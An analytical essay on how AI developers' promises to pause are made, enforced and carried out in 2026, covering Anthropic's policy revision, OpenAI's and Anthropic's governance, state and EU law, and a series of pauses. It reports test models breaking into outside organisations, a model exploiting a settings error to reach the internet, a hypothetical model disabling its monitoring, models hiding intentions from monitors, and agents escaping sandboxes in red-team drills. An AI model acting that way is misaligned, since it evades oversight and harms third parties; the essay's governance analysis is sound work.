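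This explains well why the policy did not produce regulation, but it is a weaker reason for Anthropic to relax its own rule. When the evidence about biological risk was unclear, the company applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It could have done the same at higher thresholds, though the safeguards would have been much more expensive.

Anthropic replies that some of them might be impossible for one company. It cites RAND's judgment that level 5 security, designed to resist the most capable attackers in the world, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. But in version 3.0 Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the industry. RAND's judgment about level 5 doesn't show that Anthropic could not have reached the level it had previously set for itself.

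Anthropic has evidence that the earlier stages worked. The policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and it applied ASL-3 safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such documents. This shows that a promise can make a company prepare for a threshold. But because Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards, its success with them is little evidence of whether it would have paused if it could not.

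### The critics' case

Many people had understood the policy as binding on Anthropic. One critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Karnofsky accepts that the policy easily gave this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He says his own case for such policies always depended on their leading to regulation, and that he had written about exceptions for cases where rivals were careless.

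The texts support the critics about the first version. Its exception was so narrow that it was nearly accurate to call the promise binding, except that Anthropic could rewrite the policy. From October 2024 it was misleading to call the promise binding, because an ordinary competitor could release the company from its duty. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic let people go on believing the promise was binding. They were less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because of the exception and partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

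The charge that people relied on the promise is harder to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and so made future trust between companies and with governments harder. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance, but thinks it should still bear the consequences. Some critics say that people chose careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky suspects this is partly true, but he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom and what they did as a result. Private conversations leave little evidence, so the lack of accounts does not settle the matter. Anthropic did publish the promise and recruit staff while it was in force, and Amodei says that many people joined the company because of its responsible practices.

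Critics also object to the timing. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote in its update notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

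The rule was therefore becoming more demanding when Anthropic changed it, as one would expect if the company faced a time-inconsistency problem. But a pause was not necessarily imminent. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case, and it would have had to stop only if it could not do so. On the same day as the note, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered part of what that case would have needed. Anthropic may have changed the rule to avoid a pause, or because it had concluded that the threshold was a poor measure of danger. Its later trouble in defining the replacement makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

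A more basic objection is that a company has not really made a promise if it can change it at any time. On this view, a pause always depended mainly on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. The policy's amendment rules leave it open to this objection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, without advance notice, and the policy does not require models already in training to stay under the old rules.

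In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is a little too harsh, because the duties to publish risk reports and to delay in two situations are written as firm commitments. But Anthropic can amend those duties by the same procedure it used to remove the promise to pause.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays an exchange from October in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the commitment to pause among his reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had badly hurt the company, including its delay of Mythos, its strict biological filters and its clash with the defence department. If his account is right, Anthropic sometimes accepts large losses for the sake of its principles. But it made most of these decisions case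 by case, and a rival or regulator deciding whether to rely on Anthropic to stop would need to know what it will do in future.

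## Boards, trusts and laws that can enforce the rule

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the people who had to keep it could also amend it. A stop rule is harder to drop if someone else enforces it. The enforcer could be inside the company, such as a board committee or a trust that chooses the directors, or outside it, such as a regulator or the attorney general of a US state. How much any of them can do depends on what they can order, what they can see, who can remove them, and whether they are willing to use their power.

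The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful benchmark because it reviews evidence before a medical device that uses AI goes on sale, and can later issue a recall or withdraw the device's authorisation. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and rated the FDA's as strong on accountability, meaning that an overseer can get information, demand reasons and impose consequences. He considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest institutional design of the six. These are one analyst's ratings, but no regulator in America or Europe can keep a frontier model off the market until the regulator approves it, as the FDA can with a medical device.

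### What a public benefit corporation may do

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue stockholders' financial interests together with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter.

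In an ordinary Delaware company, stockholders may sue directors who give up profit purely for the good of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can reply that the law required them to weigh that good. They may hold back a model or turn down a customer without having to show that stockholders will eventually gain. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

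But the law requires directors to balance the three interests without ranking them, so it does not force them to choose safety. A court will generally accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. On the same facts, one board could stop training and another continue, and both might pass this test. Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

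People harmed by the company's AI cannot sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. Only stockholders can, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less. About 18,800 shares would have met the $2 million threshold at $106.45, Anthropic's closing share price on the day it announced its six-week training delay. Many investors can afford that, but they may well sue because they think the company was too cautious.

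### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say when it reorganised its business as a PBC in October 2025. They allowed the change on certain terms. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

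This duty is stricter than the ordinary rule for PBCs because it ranks one interest above the others. The terms forbid a director from releasing a dangerous model to meet a revenue target. But a director who considers only the mission may still believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a careless rival, so the duty does not settle the conflict between safety now and safety later. It also applies only if the directors recognise that they are deciding a safety issue, and a launch date or a computing budget can look like ordinary business.

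The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. It can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The terms give the committee oversight of both development and deployment, but they explicitly let it halt only releases. The committee could argue that its power to require safeguards also lets it stop training or internal use. The drafters should have made this clear, because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and a power to halt releases would not have stopped them.

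The Foundation's board decides who sits on the committee. Within a year of the reorganisation, two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, could not also sit on the company's board. All the others were allowed to serve on both, so most of the people who can replace the committee may also be responsible for the company's results.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help staff speak frankly, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the committee intervenes often or never.

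OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance, and they can go to court if the charity neglects its purpose. They do not approve individual models, and they depend largely on OpenAI or a whistleblower to learn that a model is dangerous.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its greatest power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board belonged to the non-profit and had no duty to make money for investors, so it seemed unusually well placed to resist commercial pressure.

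The board that removed Altman held out for less than a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return on the night of 21 November. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had already changed his mind and signed the employees' letter.

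No investor had the legal power to dismiss OpenAI's directors, but the employees could quit and leave the board with almost nothing to govern. Microsoft's offer to hire them made this threat credible because they would lose little by leaving. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have been cancelled if the company collapsed.

The board also had trouble finding out what was happening inside the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. An enforcer will find it hard to build a case against a chief executive if it relies on that executive for information.

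The episode is weaker evidence about stop rules than people often assume, because the directors never ordered a halt to a model. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors gave staff few reasons for removing him. A board that left the chief executive in place, halted one model and showed employees the test that model had failed might have kept their support.

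### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns no money but lets it elect directors. The trust gained this power in stages and can now fill four of the board's seven seats. According to Anthropic's *the long term benefit trust*, the arrangements should insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

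The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or order a halt directly, at least under the powers that NDTV Profit found in the prospectus. To stop a model, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, then persuade or replace the directors they had elected. Those directors would then have to win a vote and order management to stop. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which it may do through its influence over the board. The company must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes that this is meant to give the trust time to act through the directors.

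Even the trust's majority on the board lapsed for more than four months in 2026. Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The chief executive, Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he and the other two stockholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's directors. There is no sign that they did, and the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

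The trust has also had vacancies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs's appointment in October brought it to four trustees, one short of its full five. The others were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. If trustees can hope for a senior job at the company, they are not fully insulated from it, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was a lenient trustee.

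The four are experienced, but none made a career in AI safety. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust can partly make up for this by using its power to request outside reviews of risk reports. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both.

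### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81 billion. Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The company gave a single Class F share to an entity owned by its seven co-founders, and that share always carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the Class A shares carry the other 49.9 percent, so their holders cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide.

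The trust still elects a majority of the board, and the founders can now choose the rest. Anthropic uses an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister.

This structure protects a decision to pause from outside investors. If Anthropic stops work on a model and its share price collapses, stockholders can complain or sell, but they cannot elect directors who would restart the work. A listed company with ordinary shares might face a campaign to replace its board within months.

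The trust gives less protection against the founders. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain matters through Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who goes to work for a rival loses the Class E shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). So if the founders wanted to continue with a model and the trust wanted to stop it, the outcome could depend on the staff, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

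Employees who have promised shares to charity may care more about the mission than most, and they might side with the trust. But how much they can give depends on the share price, so someone who expects to fund malaria treatment or AI safety research with Anthropic stock has an unselfish reason to want the company to keep growing.

The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint entity for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. When it ends, the Class F and Class E shares cease to exist without payment. The trust would then be much more powerful, but if AI is advancing as fast as Anthropic says, the most dangerous decisions may come before that.

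The listing did let outsiders see more. The trust's governing agreement was private until October, when Anthropic filed it with its prospectus, along with the founders' agreement. Now that the company is listed, investors can also sue it and the securities regulator can act against it if it misleads the market about a material matter, which could include its safety practices. That gives it a reason to describe its conduct accurately, but it would not be misleading the market if it openly decided to continue with a risky model.

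Within two weeks of the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. Neither the Associated Press report on WPXI nor the CNN report on Scripps News mentions an order from the board or the trust. The delay shows that a chief executive can postpone training under the new structure, but not what would happen if he refused to.

### A technical authority without a schedule

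Boards and trusts meet occasionally and rely mostly on what others tell them. The investigation of a space shuttle accident led to a proposal for an enforcer much closer to the engineering.

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck the left wing shortly after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Managers were under pressure to meet a deadline for building the International Space Station, and engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have to prove it was safe.

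The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would alone be able to grant exceptions to them. The authority would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

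At an AI developer, a similar body would set the capability thresholds, decide whether a model had failed a test, and be the only one able to grant exceptions. In the hypothetical case of the model that switched off its monitoring software in 4 out of 100 runs, this body would have decided whether those runs were failures, so the head of product could not have dismissed them as quirks of the simulation. It would also have its own testers, whereas a board committee usually depends on staff who report to the chief executive.

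Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic separates the roles this far. At both companies, someone responsible for the schedule helps decide whether to delay it for safety reasons.

Many employees of AI companies own stock, so a safety official can lose a lot of money by halting a profitable model, a problem that the Columbia board did not face. A developer could pay the authority's staff in cash and set its budget several years in advance, which would bring the authority closer to the independence that the board wanted.

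An authority that loses nothing from delay may also refuse too much. It would see the accidents it failed to prevent, but probably not the patients who died waiting for a treatment that a delayed model might have helped find. The case for independence is therefore strongest where a mistake would be irreversible. It also depends on having a test that people trust. After the Columbia accident, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and made a large hole in it, which ended most of the argument about whether foam could have caused the damage. No comparable test can yet show whether a model has stopped a behaviour or learned to hide it.

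### What the laws compel

A law could require a developer to stop, to follow its own framework, or only to disclose what it does. The table compares three laws with the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026.

| Measure | Can it force a stop? | Must a developer follow its own framework? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, unless the developer's framework contains a stop rule | Yes | $1 million per violation |
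| New York, RAISE Act | No, with the same exception | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, for sale or supply in the EU | Not as such, but it must assess and reduce serious risks | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | No | No legal duty | None |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and comply with it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of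 how they assess the risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a source of information other than the company's management. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

SB 53 does not require the framework to contain a stop rule, but if a developer includes one, breaking it violates the law. A promise such as OpenAI's to "halt further development" can therefore become legally binding. A court would have trouble enforcing such a promise if the wording left unclear when it applied. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models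 that could also act autonomously for long periods.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature had passed a much stronger version, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines. Removing the ban mattered more, because it would have applied regardless of what a developer had written in its own framework.

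The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine developers that do not comply. Of the four, this power is the closest to the FDA's, but it covers only the European market, so a developer in California could withdraw a model from Europe and continue training its successor.

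The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also covers earlier stages. Signatories commit to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each developer defines "acceptable" in its own framework, but the Commission can question the definition. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act in other ways.

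The White House Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the accord gives the government no legal power to punish a company that abandons it. It may still help, because a new audit or committee could give other enforcers information they would otherwise lack.

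Legislators can also weaken or remove these powers. Congress could override (preempt) the state laws with a federal one. According to thezvi, Amodei argued in his November essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with only a duty to disclose, a developer could break its own framework without breaking any American law of this kind.

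### One framework for the law, another for the company

A law that makes a developer follow its own framework is only as demanding as the framework. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without advance notice, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that expects a model to cross a threshold can raise the threshold first, train the model, and give its reasons afterwards. California could penalise it for publishing late or for misleading the public, but generally not for choosing a weaker rule.

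A developer can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. thezvi writes that Anthropic prepared a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as evidence that the company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 when it added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. If only the compliance document counts as the developer's framework under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the other document would not by itself violate the duty to follow that framework.

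One innocent reason to have two documents is that a company may want to promise more than the law requires, or experiment with a new safeguard, without risking a fine each time it falls short. If legislators made every voluntary promise enforceable, companies would probably make fewer of them. Having two documents is harder to defend when a company tells the public that its strict policy governs its conduct but tells the regulator that only the other document binds it. The existence of two documents does not show that Anthropic has done this.

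SB 53 may reward developers for writing their frameworks as vaguely as its requirements allow. A developer that promises to halt at a certain threshold can be fined for continuing, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" has little to fear. thezvi has a related worry about Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk reports, since he cannot see how to specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

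Legislators could close much of this gap without writing every technical threshold. They could require each framework to state when the developer will stop and what evidence will let it restart. They could also hold each model to the version of the framework in force when its training began, unless the new version is stricter. And they could treat any published safety policy as part of the framework unless the company clearly labels it as non-binding, so that customers and recruits would know which promises a state could enforce.

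### A fine compared with a delay

Even a clear legal duty will have little effect if breaking it costs less than obeying it. In the simple model of a promise to stop, the penalty *P* has to make up the difference between what the developer loses by stopping and what it gains. A rough calculation shows how small the American fines are.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $183 million a day. At that rate it earned $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about eight minutes. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the fine and the revenue lost by delaying a release, because customers keep using the older models during a delay and some wait for the new one.

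Suppose instead that a six-week delay costs the company 5 percent of its revenue over those weeks. Six weeks' revenue is about $7.7 billion, so the loss is about $380 million. Fines would match that loss only after about 380 violations at California's maximum, or nearly 130 at New York's higher rate. If the company considered only the maximum Californian fine for one violation, it would stop only if the delay cost less than about 0.013 percent of its revenue for those six weeks.

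The European maximum is much larger, but it is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it can be several times too small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the maximum for a violation in 2026 would be about $138 million, well below the assumed loss. The maximum for a violation in 2027 would be at least about $1 billion, because revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone was about $33 billion.

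The company would also consider how likely a fine is. If it put the chance of paying $1 billion at one in three, the expected fine would be about $330 million. This is again less than the assumed cost of waiting. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they may not act until years after the company has earned the money.

Besides fines, a company that breaks a rule might lose customers, staff and the trust of officials, and people harmed by its model could sue. But lawsuits deter least where the danger is greatest. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by International Business Times. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, it would pay no more for a worse disaster.

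Stopping may also cost less than companies fear. Amodei said that holding back models had led to "costly delays", but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day he announced the six-week delay. Other news may have contributed, and a one-day rise is a poor measure of revenue lost later. Still, it is evidence that investors don't always punish a company for waiting.

An order to withhold or withdraw a model deters more reliably than a fine because it takes away the revenue the developer hoped to earn by continuing. Amodei has called for rules that would block training and deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would cover the stages that a European recall does not, and it would apply to a developer regardless of its own framework.

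## Carrying out a pause

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work on their own models about ten times, usually without a rule that clearly required it. To carry out a pause, a developer has to notice a problem, decide to act, choose which work to stop, use the time, and judge when to restart. The two companies generally used the time well but were much vaguer about the conditions for restarting.

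The table sorts the pauses by what caused them. "Incident" means a model had already done something it should not have, and "choice" means the company acted without an incident or a clear duty.

| Basis | What stopped | Dates in 2026 | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule, in part | OpenAI: much of the work on GPT-6 Astra, and its release | From 7 August; release in early September | Work that met stricter controls |
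| Incident | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models, and research tasks that could run code or reach the internet | July and August; the training stopped for two weeks | Tasks that OpenAI had cleared individually |
| Incident | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer | Less risky training |
| Incident | OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Tests of its own defences |
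| Choice | Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | Sale of other models |
| Choice | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs |
| Choice | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Sale of GPT-6 Astra |
| Choice | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | November to January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research |
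| Choice | Anthropic: general release of some new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Sale of existing models |
| Choice | Anthropic: use of a new frontier model to improve the next | 14 days after each model's training | Safety and security research |

The sorting is rough. OpenAI, for instance, held back its largest reinforcement learning (RL) run partly because of an incident and partly because of early test results from Astra. RL is a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

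### Noticing the problem

A developer cannot pause in response to an incident until it knows the incident happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Other developers also learned of such incidents late or disclosed them late. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) also reports that four Anthropic models reached outside systems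 during test sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten this delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes small programs, called classifiers, that inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

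If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false. This is a small-scale stop rule that puts the burden of proof on continuing. A task could still run for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, far less than 10 hours.

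The system can also miss things. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* notes that, in OpenAI's own 2025 research, a model that knew it was being watched could learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. The classifiers may help because they do not depend on what the model writes, though a model might learn to evade them too.

OpenAI found the problem with Astra through testing, which gave the company a reason to act before the model had harmed anyone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then set Astra to work on a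 well-defended web browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both.

Such testing needs staff with enough authority to report unwelcome results. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which judges whether models pose catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. This arrangement could work well or badly, depending on whether one of them can insist on a halt when the others disagree.

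### Deciding to stop

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and tightened its restrictions on the model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House of its plans, and that it may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

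This is the only pause in the table that owes much to a written rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt only for a Critical model, and in early August OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so it did more than the framework strictly required. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so the halt that the framework requires formally began and ended with that post.

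OpenAI may still have acted reasonably, because its August restrictions had already achieved some of what the halt was meant to achieve. But the framework influenced OpenAI's actions less than its wording suggests. If OpenAI had spent August testing Astra without restricting it, then declared it Critical and adequately protected on the same day, OpenAI could have claimed it had followed the same rule.

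*Path to Astra* does not identify who made these decisions. Sam Altman announced the August pause himself, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This explains his reasons, but it is too vague for anyone to predict when he would pause again.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, said four days before Altman's post that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Yet on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL for several weeks, apparently in response to the break-ins it had discovered in July. The two statements are compatible, since a company can suspend its riskiest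 training without pausing a whole model, but a reader who knew only the first would have thought that Anthropic had stopped nothing.

Staff also influence these decisions. OpenAI had recently lost several senior people from its safety teams, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had overturned a board decision because they did not trust the board's reasons, but this time the researchers had seen the problem themselves.

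Amodei was not responding to an incident when he announced Anthropic's measures on 30 November. WPXI reports that he said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A pause of this kind can come before any harm, but it depends most on who is in charge, because nothing outside the company prompts it.

### Which work stops

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first moved quickly to stop its frontier models from running in its research systems, but only on tasks that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later added a more limited and secure way to run code, and reviewed tasks one at a time before letting them resume.

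OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. By the time Altman announced this on 18 August, OpenAI had already restarted that training under tighter controls, and the main work still on hold was its largest planned RL run. OpenAI said this run was for future versions, though some reports said it would produce Astra. That is how OpenAI could keep the run on hold for most of August and still release Astra a few days after restarting it.

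Much of the work on Astra also remained suspended until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research first, which matters because stopping all work alike would also stop the people trying to correct the fault. But a company that exempts safety research has to decide what counts as safety research, and the same experiment can often make a model both more reliable and more capable.

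The September pause was broader. After a research model used an error in the system's settings to gain limited internet access, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. This stopped staff from using the newest models to help build their successors, which OpenAI's earlier pauses had allowed. The restart announcement mentions only internal use, so customers presumably kept their access to Astra throughout.

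Anthropic has delayed only the pre-training of its next model, and smaller-scale research continues. It postponed the start of a training run rather than interrupting one, although Hindustan Times described this as a pause in training. It also kept releasing models it had already trained. Tech Trenches notes that updated versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November.

If theft is the concern, delaying pre-training is sensible because Anthropic can finish its more secure computing system before there is anything new to steal. The delay does much less to reduce the danger from research that models are already carrying out.

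### Using the time

A pause lowers risk only if the developer uses it to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to give others time to prepare. OpenAI spent August isolating the systems in which models run untrusted code, restricting their network access, and removing permissions that staff and software did not need. It also changed how it trained Astra to respect limits.

*Path to Astra* offers some evidence that this last effort worked. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model facing very hard or impossible tasks could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of these tests, without the safeguards OpenAI normally applies, and Astra never did.

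The second result is striking, but a small risk can remain even when a model scores zero. For example, 100 clean tests would not rule out a true rate of about 3 percent. The evidence may also not apply to the next version of a model. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" on 1 September, and within four weeks it halted the release of the next version because its researchers were worried about it.

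In September OpenAI told teams of its own agents to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI corrected its settings, patched the software and told the suppliers about the flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites rely on, so the pause also improved security for people who had nothing to do with OpenAI.

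These repairs made it harder for a model to escape without making it less likely to try. OpenAI may have worked on that too, as it did with Astra, but its account of September is almost entirely about security. A company with a rapidly improving model would be unwise to rely on security alone, because the next model may find a gap that this year's agents missed.

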